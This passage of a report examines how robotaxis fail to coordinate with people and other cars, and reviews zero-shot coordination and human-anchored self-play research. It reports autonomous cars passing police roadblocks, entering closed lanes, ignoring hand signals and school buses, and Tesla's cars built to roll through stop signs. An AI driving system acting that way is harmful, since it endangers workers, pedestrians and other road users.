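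This is the bottleneck from the start of the report, but with software driving every car. Nothing in the description suggests that the cars failed to see each other, so it looks like a failure to coordinate. Human drivers would normally resolve this by one edging forward while another backs up, and it isn't clear why that didn't work here. The Zoox may have been in the way, or there may have been too little room for anyone to pass. The only evidence is one video and a second-hand description of it. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) confirms that the video exists but adds little detail.

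快科技 blames the standoff on the lack of any way for different companies' cars to negotiate. That may be partly right, but human drivers usually work out who goes first from each other's movements alone. Cars from the same company can also get stuck. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* describes three Waymos that came to a standstill on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco. Two of them had touched, however, so they may have stopped because of the collision rather than a failure to settle which car should go first.

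In a second Austin standoff, in November, a Cybercab passenger photographed a Waymo stopped nose to nose with their car and another Waymo waiting behind the Cybercab. According to the passenger's account in Alvarez (2026), *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, the first Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane. That breaks a written law, not a tacit convention. The Waymo may have misread the junction's layout, but the photograph cannot confirm this.

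Encounters between robotaxis will probably become more common. Alvarez reports that the number of vehicles registered to Tesla's robotaxi service in Texas passed 1,000 in late October, and Waymo is expanding in several cities. Herger points out that developers trained these cars to cope with the erratic behaviour of human drivers, and that other robotaxis behave differently.

### Police, cones and hand signals

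The events that led regulators to act in November 2026 involved people who had temporarily changed the rules of the road. Highway police sometimes create a rolling roadblock, also called a traffic break, so that crews can clear debris or an accident. In California, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars join the freeway, turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, and drivers are supposed to stay behind them.

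On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass patrol cars that were doing this. Footage showed an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The day before, three Waymos had driven into a section of Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) also dates the Route 101 incident to 5 November.

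Waymo's robotaxis had already had trouble with freeway construction. The company paused freeway service in several cities in May, and its June recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some of the vehicles had driven past ramp-closure signs. Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year.

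On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the company's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It continued to operate on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

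Waymo then filed two recalls on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned places where people direct traffic by hand. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, some of which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Such recalls require only a software update, so the cars stayed in service.

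Citing the federal notice for the first recall, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that at least eight cars drove into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated its software to keep cars away from such lanes. A few days later, three more entered lanes that workers had coned off. This may be the Burlingame incident, although California dates that one to the day before the update.

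Driving into closed lanes is the clearest breach of a legal duty. Workers mark closures with signs and cones so that drivers do not have to know any local custom. The notice, as Wilkins quotes it, attributes the incursions to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which covers both failing to perceive a closure and failing to act on it.

The rolling roadblock is harder to classify because drivers have a legal duty to obey the police, but no sign explains what a patrol car's weaving means, and another manoeuvre could have come to mean the same thing. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks when he first encountered one in California. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind because he reasoned that an officer swerving with the lights on probably did not want to be passed. A driver can therefore follow this convention without having learned it, by working out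 what the other person is trying to do. The Waymo presumably detected the patrol cars as vehicles but did not infer what they were doing.

Laws and drivers' handbooks cover hand signals, so a robotaxi that drives off against an officer's signal breaks a legal duty. To obey, the car has to notice the person, recognise that they are directing traffic and give their gestures priority over the lights. A police lieutenant told the Austin Chronicle that driverless cars were "complying more with traffic signals" than with officers. That would make sense if the cars were trained or programmed mainly for ordinary junctions, where following the lights is nearly always right. Obeying everyone who waves isn't enough either, and Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer.

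These cars have also broken explicit rules that do not depend on reading people or knowing local custom, such as the law on stopping for school buses. The Austin Chronicle also reports a November 2025 letter in which the city's school district said Waymos had passed stopped school buses 19 times that school year, once just after a student had crossed in front.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a robotaxi's mistake came from a learned policy or from a rule that an engineer wrote. Waymo has published research on learned driving models, but the research does not show which part of its system decided to pass the patrol cars. Brown's team calls the cars' performance on the road a closely guarded trade secret.

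In November 2026, a Tesla driver in San Francisco filmed a line of Waymos behind a van that had apparently stopped in its lane. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, counts 23 Waymos and says that a double solid line kept them from passing. The cars may have followed a coded rule against crossing such lines, a learned policy trained on few examples of people crossing them, or a learned policy of following whatever vehicle was ahead, and the film can't show which because all three would look the same.

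Remote operators are sometimes involved in robotaxi errors. Electrek (2026) describes a Tesla robotaxi that stopped for an obstacle and then drove through it, and notes that the video does not show whether a remote operator had stepped in. In an earlier case in Houston, an operator drove a Tesla robotaxi into a tree stump while trying to get it out of a dead-end street.

Recall documents are more informative than videos because companies have to describe the defect to a regulator. But they can still leave the defect's origin unclear, since "a software update" may mean a new rule, a retrained model or a corrected map. The incidents therefore show what robotaxis do on the road but are weaker evidence about the training failures covered in earlier sections.

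### Fewer crashes, more disruption

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison in July 2026, and Waymo released its own new figures in September.

| Analysis | Measure | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, about 50 million miles | Crashes | 68% lower (1.28 against 4.06 per million miles) |
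| IIHS, Phoenix | Crashes | 76% lower |
| IIHS, Los Angeles | Crashes | 71% lower |
| IIHS, San Francisco | Crashes | 35% lower |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Crashes that caused injury | 82% lower |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Crashes that caused serious injury | 95% lower |

The overall IIHS rates come from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), and the city figures come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim of 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had roughly 1,025. Alvarez gives the figure for serious injuries.

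The size of the advantage is debatable. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The advantage also varies by location, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as the exception. But the two analyses both show a large advantage.

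No comparable case exists yet for Tesla. By July 2026 its robotaxis had driven only about 380,000 miles without supervision, and Motor1 reports that the company had filed 22 incident reports with federal regulators. An incident rate calculated from these figures would be misleading, because the reports may include supervised drives and very minor incidents.

A car can crash less and still disrupt other people because most crashes have little to do with conventions. In the statement Wilkins quotes, Waymo attributes its record to avoiding crashes caused by human impairment, distraction or error. A robotaxi never drives drunk or looks at a phone, so it could avoid many crashes even if it misread every pedestrian's wave.

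Confusing encounters also happen far more often than crashes. At the IIHS rate, a Waymo crashes about once in 780,000 miles, compared with about once in 246,000 for a human driver. If a robotaxi confused somebody once every 100 miles, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be about 7,800 such encounters for every crash, and doubling them might not noticeably change the crash rate.

Caution can improve a robotaxi's crash statistics while delaying or endangering other drivers. A car that stops whenever it is unsure is unlikely to hit anything, but the drivers behind it have to wait or take a risk by swerving around it. If two of them collide, the robotaxi may not count as part of the crash. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) questions the assumption that stopping is a safe fallback, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Its examples include stationary robotaxis that blocked traffic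 and a delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine.

Crash rates also omit dangers that have not yet led to a crash, so the DMV's order and the IIHS study can both be right. The three cars in the closed lanes near Burlingame added nothing to Waymo's crash figures because they hit nobody, but the workers there had reason to think the lanes were empty.

### Which customs a machine should follow

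People expect drivers to break traffic laws often, which complicates the assumption made so far that a robotaxi should behave as people expect. Drivers roll through stop signs and exceed the speed limit, and in Pittsburgh a driver waiting to turn left will often turn as soon as the light goes green, before oncoming traffic starts moving. This "Pittsburgh left" violates Pennsylvania law, which requires drivers turning left to yield, but on narrow streets without turning lanes it prevents one waiting car from holding up everyone behind it.

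Tesla has tested how far regulators will tolerate such habits. From October 2020, some cars with its driver-assistance software could roll through four-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to Tesla's early 2022 recall report, they did so only if they detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and no road at the junction had a speed limit above 30 miles per hour. After meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature through a software update. It knew of no crashes caused by the feature. Given the speed threshold and list of conditions, engineers had evidently written the rolling stop as a rule, which means they designed the cars to break the law.

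The first argument for strictly obeying traffic laws is that they are public. A pedestrian can look up what a car must do at a stop sign, but not what a company has decided its cars may do. Rolling stops also mostly endanger people the driver failed to notice, and Tesla's conditions for allowing them depended on the car having detected everyone.

The size of a fleet also matters. Suppose that a rolling stop has a one-in-ten-million chance of injuring someone. A person who makes ten a day would injure someone about once in 2,700 years. If each of 4,488 robotaxis made 100 a day, the fleet would injure someone about every three weeks. Human drivers who made as many rolling stops in total would do as much harm, but with the fleet, a single company has chosen that risk for everyone.

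Those who want machines to fit in reply that strictly obeying the law also causes problems, many of them for other road users. The 23 Waymos behind the van are an example, if the double line was what kept them there. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a rider complains that a robotaxi may have to drive another kilometre to make a legal U-turn and then come back. Another says that it keeps braking hard when other cars change lanes or overtake. Speed is the most serious example. In 2014, an engineer on the Google project that later became Waymo told Reuters that its cars could exceed the limit by up to 10 miles per hour, because driving much more slowly than surrounding traffic can be dangerous.

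The argument for fitting in is stronger for some of the three habits than for others. A rolling stop saves the driver a few seconds, but other people can coordinate well with a car that stops fully, so the rolling stop is hardly a convention in Lewis's sense. Making full stops may do little more than annoy the driver behind.

The Pittsburgh left is a convention, because the two drivers need to agree on who goes first and either order would work. A robotaxi can wait its turn when it wants to turn left, but expect oncoming drivers to turn in front of it when the light turns green, and let them. Pausing briefly at a green light causes little delay and usually breaks no law. The robotaxi needs to know the custom even if it never uses it, because one that knew only the written rule might drive into the turning car.

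That compromise does not work for speeding, because a car on a freeway cannot both keep to the limit and match traffic going 10 miles per hour over it. Staying in the slow lane reduces the conflict but does not remove it.

So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves when their cars may break traffic laws and how assertively they drive. Tesla chose when its cars could roll through stop signs, and regulators stepped in more than a year later. The Wall Street Journal describes Waymos in San Francisco that bend traffic laws and seem impatient with pedestrians. Residents had no vote on how assertive the cars should be. With imitation learning, possibly nobody decides, because a policy that copies human drivers will roll through stop signs if they do. If the recordings come from several cities, the policy may also mix their customs.

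In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a crowd of pedestrians. The commissions discussed a "digital highway code", which would state the rules of the road precisely enough for software to follow, but doubted that anyone could write exact rules for every situation in advance. They favoured a forum where developers and regulators could work through difficult cases.

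The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves some room for judgement. It requires a self-driving car to be able to travel legally, but defines this as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. In Pittsburgh, such a driver might well let an oncoming car turn left first. The Act's wording does not settle whether that driver would ever take the Pittsburgh left, so someone will have to decide this in advance.

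## Training for unfamiliar partners without human data

Engineers who cannot list the local conventions can try to train agents that need as few as possible. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine several companies building agents, such as self-driving cars, that will later have to work together. The companies can agree on a training method but not on what the agents will do. Cooperating with a partner one has never met is called zero-shot coordination. Researchers usually measure it by cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. They hope that agents that do well in cross-play will also coordinate well with people.

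### Other-play

In the left-right game, swapping the names of the two sides changes nothing, so nothing in the game can lead two separate runs to the same side. Other-play starts from a list of such relabellings. Each relabelling φ renames the states, observations and actions of a game but leaves its probabilities and rewards as they were. If *J*(π₁, π₂) is the average reward that two policies earn together, self-play looks for the pair that maximises *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

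average over all φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

Each copy of the agent gets its own random relabelling at the start of every training game. A policy that relies on an arbitrary choice then scores badly, because its partner has usually made a different one.

In Hu and colleagues' standard example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. With no way to agree, they can only guess, and they match one time in ten. If one lever instead pays only 0.9, the other nine are still interchangeable and can be relabelled in 9! = 362,880 ways without moving the 0.9 lever. An agent that always pulls one particular 1-point lever matches a relabelled partner one time in nine and averages 0.11, while one that always pulls the 0.9 lever averages 0.9. Mixing the two does not help. If the agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *q*, it averages 0.9*q*²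 + (1 − *q*)²/9, which is only 0.25 when *q* is one half.

Self-play agents would never choose the 0.9 lever, because two copies that train together can settle on a lever worth 1.0. In the experiment, self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed when paired with agents from other runs, while other-play agents earned 0.9 in both cases.

The researchers then tried Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate to build five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The maximum score is 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and have a limited supply of hints. Each hint points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Renaming the colours doesn't change the game, so other-play shuffles them. Adding this to SAD, then the leading self-play method for Hanabi, raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, with almost no loss in self-play.

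Shuffling the colours does not prevent every private code. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works whatever the colours are called. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a simpler example, in which two agents choose between two levers twice and see each other's first choice before making the second. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. People would probably repeat, following precedent as Lewis described, but other-play rates the two policies as equally good. An agent that repeats will always fail in the second round when paired with one that switches.

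### Off-belief learning and fictitious co-play

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that changes how an agent interprets its partner's moves. The agent picks the action that would be best if all past moves had come from a fixed policy π₀ and all future moves came from the policy it is learning. If π₀ is random, past moves carry no hidden message, and a hint that a card is green means only that it is green. In a test game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob guesses which, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. Self-play agents used the light as a code, but the code varied between training runs, so pairs from separate runs scored 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. Off-belief agents showed Bob the animal and scored 5 every time. Repeating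 the training with the new policy as π₀ adds one level of inference about the partner.

Fictitious co-play prepares an agent for partners with many different conventions. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed. They saved a copy of each agent at the start of training, at about half its final reward and at the end, to represent partners of different skill. They then froze these 96 policies and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them. Because the frozen policies do not change, the new agent has to adapt to them.

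"Off-Belief Learning" compares several methods in two-player Hanabi and also pairs the resulting agents with a bot that imitates human games from an online platform.

| Training method | Score with its own copy | With separate runs | With the human-like bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, one level | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
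| Off-belief learning, four levels | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

An agent that infers nothing from its partner's moves can therefore score nearly 21 out of 25 with a copy of itself, so Hanabi depends less on conventions than one might expect. The other-play row shows that cross-play can be a misleading test. Other-play agents from separate runs worked well together but scored lower with the human-like bot than one-level off-belief agents did.

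### Overcooked with human partners

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. One kitchen is a ring, where the cooks block each other unless both go clockwise or both anticlockwise. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) paired each of 60 people with one kind of agent. Self-play agents usually expected one direction on any stretch of the ring, and they kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, these agents used only one, and might wait beside it while the person filled the other.

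Agents trained with a model of human players earned significantly more reward with people than the self-play agents did. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned the self-play agents' habits and kept out of their way. When people adapt like this, they can hide an agent's failure to coordinate.

Strouse and colleagues tested whether training with a variety of partners could replace human data. Their 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams delivered significantly more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with a self-play agent or an agent trained with a model of human players. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to both, although its lead over the agent trained with the human model was only just significant (p = 0.047). That model was based on about half of the five games recorded per kitchen,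 so the result does not show that training with varied partners would beat training with a large set of human recordings.

Much of the benefit came from training with partners of varying skill. The fictitious co-play agent and a stand-in for a human player together delivered 10.6 soups per game. That figure fell to 4.7 when the agent trained with all 32 fully trained partners but not their earlier, less skilled versions. Those 32 partners could still have had different conventions, so that kind of variety was not enough by itself. Increasing the number of partners from 32 to 128 raised deliveries only from 10.6 to 10.8.

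All the training partners also pursue the official reward, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so every partner in the pool learns to cook onions. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the fictitious co-play agent spoiled the plan.

### What Hanabi players thought of their partners

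Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board game club to each play one game of Hanabi with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives, which ends the game early, in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent.

However, a good score did not make people like an agent. In 2021, 29 adults each played three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but the participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and felt that it understood them better. The three people who reached 24 points with the other-play agent all reported the strongest preference for SmartBot that the questionnaire allowed.

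Novices rated the other-play agent much higher than experienced players did. Experienced players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss their play afterwards, so they may have expected hints to mean things that the agent had never learned. One participant complained that it ignored the information it received. Removing some arbitrary conventions from the agent's play had not taught it the ones these players used.

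Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, ran a larger Hanabi experiment with 241 participants. They measured properties of the agents in tests without human players, then compared these measurements with the participants' preferences. How varied an agent's actions were and how well it teamed up with other AI agents both predicted those preferences better than the team's final score did.

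### Results from 2025 and 2026

Testing with people is slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used a large collection of human games to build Hanabi agents that stand in for people in their *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They released only 3,079 games to other researchers to encourage methods that need little human data. They kept the agents on a controlled system.

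Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained on many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the ones people use. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) supports the idea. Its agents trained only with copies of themselves, but across many environments, and they cooperated with new partners, including people, and in new environments. This form of self-play produces fewer habits that work in just one kitchen, perhaps because they are little use in the next.

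Predicting what a partner is about to do also seems to help. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three agents in a game where players could not see everything. They scored highest with the agent that predicted its partner's intentions and ranked it first most often.

The largest recent gains in cross-play came from language models that write programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write a policy that would work with independently written partners. The agents could test and revise their programs only by running them with copies of themselves. The table shows scores averaged over six kitchens in Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game in which teams can score below zero.

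| Method | With its own copy | With separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six kitchens, so it probably had not memorised solutions to them. But language models have learned from a great deal of human writing, so they may share ideas about the sensible way to divide up a kitchen. Other-play, by contrast, uses no human data. No people took part in these Overcooked tests.

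For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents a written description of conventions that human players use. The resulting programs beat earlier zero-shot methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions. The researchers note that the usual definition of zero-shot coordination excludes such cases, where people have agreed on conventions beforehand without training together.

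### When a convention is unavoidable

These methods help most when an agent can avoid needing an agreement by giving up a little reward, as when it chooses the 0.9 lever or shows Bob the animal. A driver at a bottleneck can similarly pull into a space at the side early, which takes a few seconds longer but is easy to understand under almost any local custom.

No such option exists for choosing a side of the road. In the left-right game, the only relabelling that changes anything swaps left and right. If an agent goes left with probability *p*, it matches its partner with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)² when the labels agree and 2*p*(1 − *p*) when they are swapped. The average is one half whatever *p* is, so other-play favours no policy over another. Off-belief learning does not determine a side either. Its inventors note that in a one-step matching game it is identical to self-play and could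 end up on either side.

Avoiding arbitrary choices can make coordination worse. Suppose everyone in a town pulls the same 1-point lever. A newcomer who picks a 1-point lever at random matches them one time in nine, but an other-play agent, which always pulls the 0.9 lever, never does. Its choice makes sense only if its partners have reasoned the same way, and Hu and colleagues do assume partners built for zero-shot coordination. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a matrix game in which success largely depends on sharing an arbitrary convention, and describes this as the inverse of what zero-shot coordination aims for.

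Defenders of the approach reply that an agent does not need to know the convention in advance if it has trained with varied partners and can adapt during play. Strouse and colleagues give the example of two agents who meet face to face and can pass on either side. A good partner switches to whichever side the other seems to prefer. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that people playing Overcooked followed several conventions, and that its agent did well partly because training had covered more than one. Two of the six kitchens in Chirra and colleagues' tests required partners to form a convention during play, and the coding agents did well there too.

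This is a good reply when the training partners cover the conventions people use, but that is hard to ensure. Five conventions with two options each give 32 combinations, and 32 partners that each settled on a combination at random would cover only about 64 per cent of them on average. An agent might learn each convention separately and cope with combinations it has not met, but this is not guaranteed. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, say that greater partner diversity often fails to produce reliable cooperation with unfamiliar partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that fictitious co-play did worse when the researchers changed how they generated the partners.

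Adapting during play also requires that mistakes do little harm. Two agents that choose left or right at random until they match, then keep to that side, will fail once on average before they succeed. With ten equal levers, they will fail nine times on average. Cooks who bump into each other can try again, but drivers who collide head-on may not be able to. A self-driving car could instead observe a few other cars before joining traffic, which would normally be enough to determine which side to use. But it would then be learning the convention from people, which this approach is meant to avoid.

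## Anchoring self-play to human data

Self-play can teach an agent to drive but can leave its choice of which side of the road to use to chance. Watching a few cars go by is enough to learn which side people use, though not how to drive. Several research groups have trained agents mainly by self-play, using a small amount of human data to steer them towards the conventions people follow.

### A few recorded actions

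Lerer and Peysakhovich call their version observationally augmented self-play. It assumes that the group an agent will join already has a stable convention, and that the agent's developers have a few records, each giving a situation *s* and the action *a* that a member of the group took there. Training then maximises

reward in the game + λ Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

The sum is over the records, and λ sets their weight. Apart from this weight, the second term is the behavioural cloning loss with the sign reversed. Keeping left and keeping right earn the same reward in self-play, but if the group keeps right, a policy that keeps left scores lower on the second term.

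In the traffic simulation, 20 recorded actions, two from each of ten agents, were enough for self-play to learn to drive on the group's side of the road. Cloning the same 20 actions produced poor drivers. In the language game, cloning worked for the speaker, which only needs one symbol for each of three landmarks. It failed badly for the listener, which also has to move around. Augmented self-play trained good listeners from relatively few records. The Stag Hunt was the hardest test because ordinary self-play had never led to joint hunting. Augmented self-play often did, given a moderate number of records from agents that hunted.

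A few records can be enough because choosing a convention takes much less information than learning a skill. If self-play narrows the options to the 32 combinations of five two-way conventions, five well-chosen observations can identify the right combination, as long as each convention shows up in the records.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove a result for a simpler kind of learning, in which the records only set the starting policy and the players then take turns switching to their best response. In games where following a convention becomes more attractive the more consistently a partner follows it, records of a convention never shrink its basin of attraction, and at least one possible record enlarges it.

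Forcing policies to match the records throughout training is riskier because it can create false equilibria. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If one must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, and only the constrained agent would gain by switching. The researchers suggest reducing λ to zero during training, although a constant λ did not create false equilibria in their experiments, which used groups of trained agents, not people.

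### Weighing the anchor against the reward

Later methods first fit a policy to human data, then penalise the agent for departing from it. The fitted policy is the anchor policy, τ. The usual measure of how far an agent's policy π is from the anchor in a given situation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D*(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(*a*) log [π(*a*) / τ(*a*)]

It is zero when both policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. If *Q*(*a*) is the reward the agent can expect from action *a*, the agent maximises

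Σ π(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help. That requires *Q*(*a*) − λ log [π(*a*) / τ(*a*)] to be the same for every action, which rearranges to

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ)

Suppose people keep right 95 per cent of the time. If both sides are worth the same to the agent, the exponential terms cancel and the agent also keeps right 95 per cent of the time. Now suppose the left is worth 0.2 more, perhaps because it shortens a bend. With λ at 0.1, the left has a weight of 0.05 × e², or about 0.37, against 0.95 for the right, so the agent goes left 28 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.5, it goes left only 7 per cent of the time.

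In self-play, the value of each side also depends on what the partner does. Without an anchor, training in the left-right game moves towards whichever side the partner chooses more than half the time. With the 95 per cent anchor and λ at 0.1, it moves towards the right whenever the partner goes right more than about 31 per cent of the time. A new network that starts near even odds will therefore end up on the right, where the reward for matching keeps it going right almost every time. With λ at 0.5, the left equilibrium disappears.

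An anchor fitted to equal numbers of recordings from two towns with opposite customs would not help. The boundary would stay at one half, so with λ at 0.1, the side would again depend on chance.

### Diplomacy against people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* applies this penalty to the game in which DORA did poorly among human-like agents. The new agent, Diplodocus, plans its moves much as DORA does, but its anchor is a policy that imitates human games. To account for players who follow that policy to different degrees, it draws each player's λ at random from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. After the first turn, it chooses its own move with λ at 0.0001. It can therefore predict human-like moves from the other players without copying human mistakes itself.

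The researchers tested four agents, each in 50 games, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people who ranged from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. An even share of the points among seven players would be 14.3 per cent.

| Agent | Use of human data in training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
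| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to a policy that imitates people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The ranks cover everyone who played at least five games and adjust for the strength of their opponents. The scores have standard errors of three or four points, so Diplodocus's lead over DORA is unlikely to be luck, but its lead over BRBot could be. In games among AI agents, where the estimates are more precise, Diplodocus-Low scored 29 per cent and BRBot 18 per cent. Three expert players also reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a Diplodocus agent both as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

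Starting self-play from human data was again not enough. An agent trained this way scored 15 per cent among the AI agents, and it became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. Diplodocus-High continued to predict them well as its play improved.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues set out to measure how much human data an anchor needs for driving. For spiced self-play, they first trained a policy to imitate 200 nine-second recordings from Waymo's public dataset, a total of 30 minutes, or 0.04 per cent of the training set. They used only the path of the data-collecting car, which an expert drove by hand.

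They then froze this anchor and trained a new policy from scratch through 20 billion steps of self-play, each simulating a tenth of a second. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. A car earned 1 for reaching its destination, lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and got nothing otherwise. By comparison, GIGAFLOW, another self-play driving system, used nine separately tuned reward terms to get natural-looking driving.

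Spiced self-play uses the KL divergence in the other direction:

*D*(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(*a*) log [τ(*a*) / π(*a*)]

The best policy then has the form π(*a*) = λτ(*a*) / (*c* − *Q*(*a*)) for actions the anchor sometimes takes, where the constant *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the effect of both penalties in the example where the wrong side is worth 0.2 more.

| Time spent on the wrong side | Penalty *D*(π ‖ τ) | Penalty *D*(τ ‖ π) |
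|---|---|---|
| People keep right 95% of the time, λ = 0.1 | 28% | 55% |
| People keep right 95% of the time, λ = 0.5 | 7% | 8% |
| People always keep right, λ = 0.1 | 0% | 50% |
| People always keep right, λ = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The Diplomacy penalty, shown in the first column of figures, rules out any action the anchor never takes, whatever the value of λ. Spiced self-play instead penalizes the agent for giving too little probability to the actions the anchor does take. An action the anchor never takes is penalized only because it leaves less probability for those actions.

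This leniency suits a small dataset, because an anchor fitted to 30 minutes of driving gives almost no probability to many sensible manoeuvres that nobody needed in that half hour. However, the agent must keep some probability on everything the anchor does, including its mistakes.

The researchers tested the policies in human replay on 10,000 scenes excluded from training. The realism score comes from a Waymo benchmark that compares agents' speeds, distances from other road users and positions on the road with those in recordings. A higher score means a closer match.

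| Method | Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| SMART (imitation) | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

Most of the benefit of the anchor came from the first half hour of driving data. The at-fault rate was 1.4 per cent with an anchor fitted to ten minutes of data, 0.6 per cent with three hours and 0.8 per cent with 30 hours.

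On its own, the anchor completed only 37 per cent of the replay drives without colliding or leaving the road, while the spiced policy completed 97 per cent. Nearly all of the spiced policy's skill therefore came from self-play and the reward.

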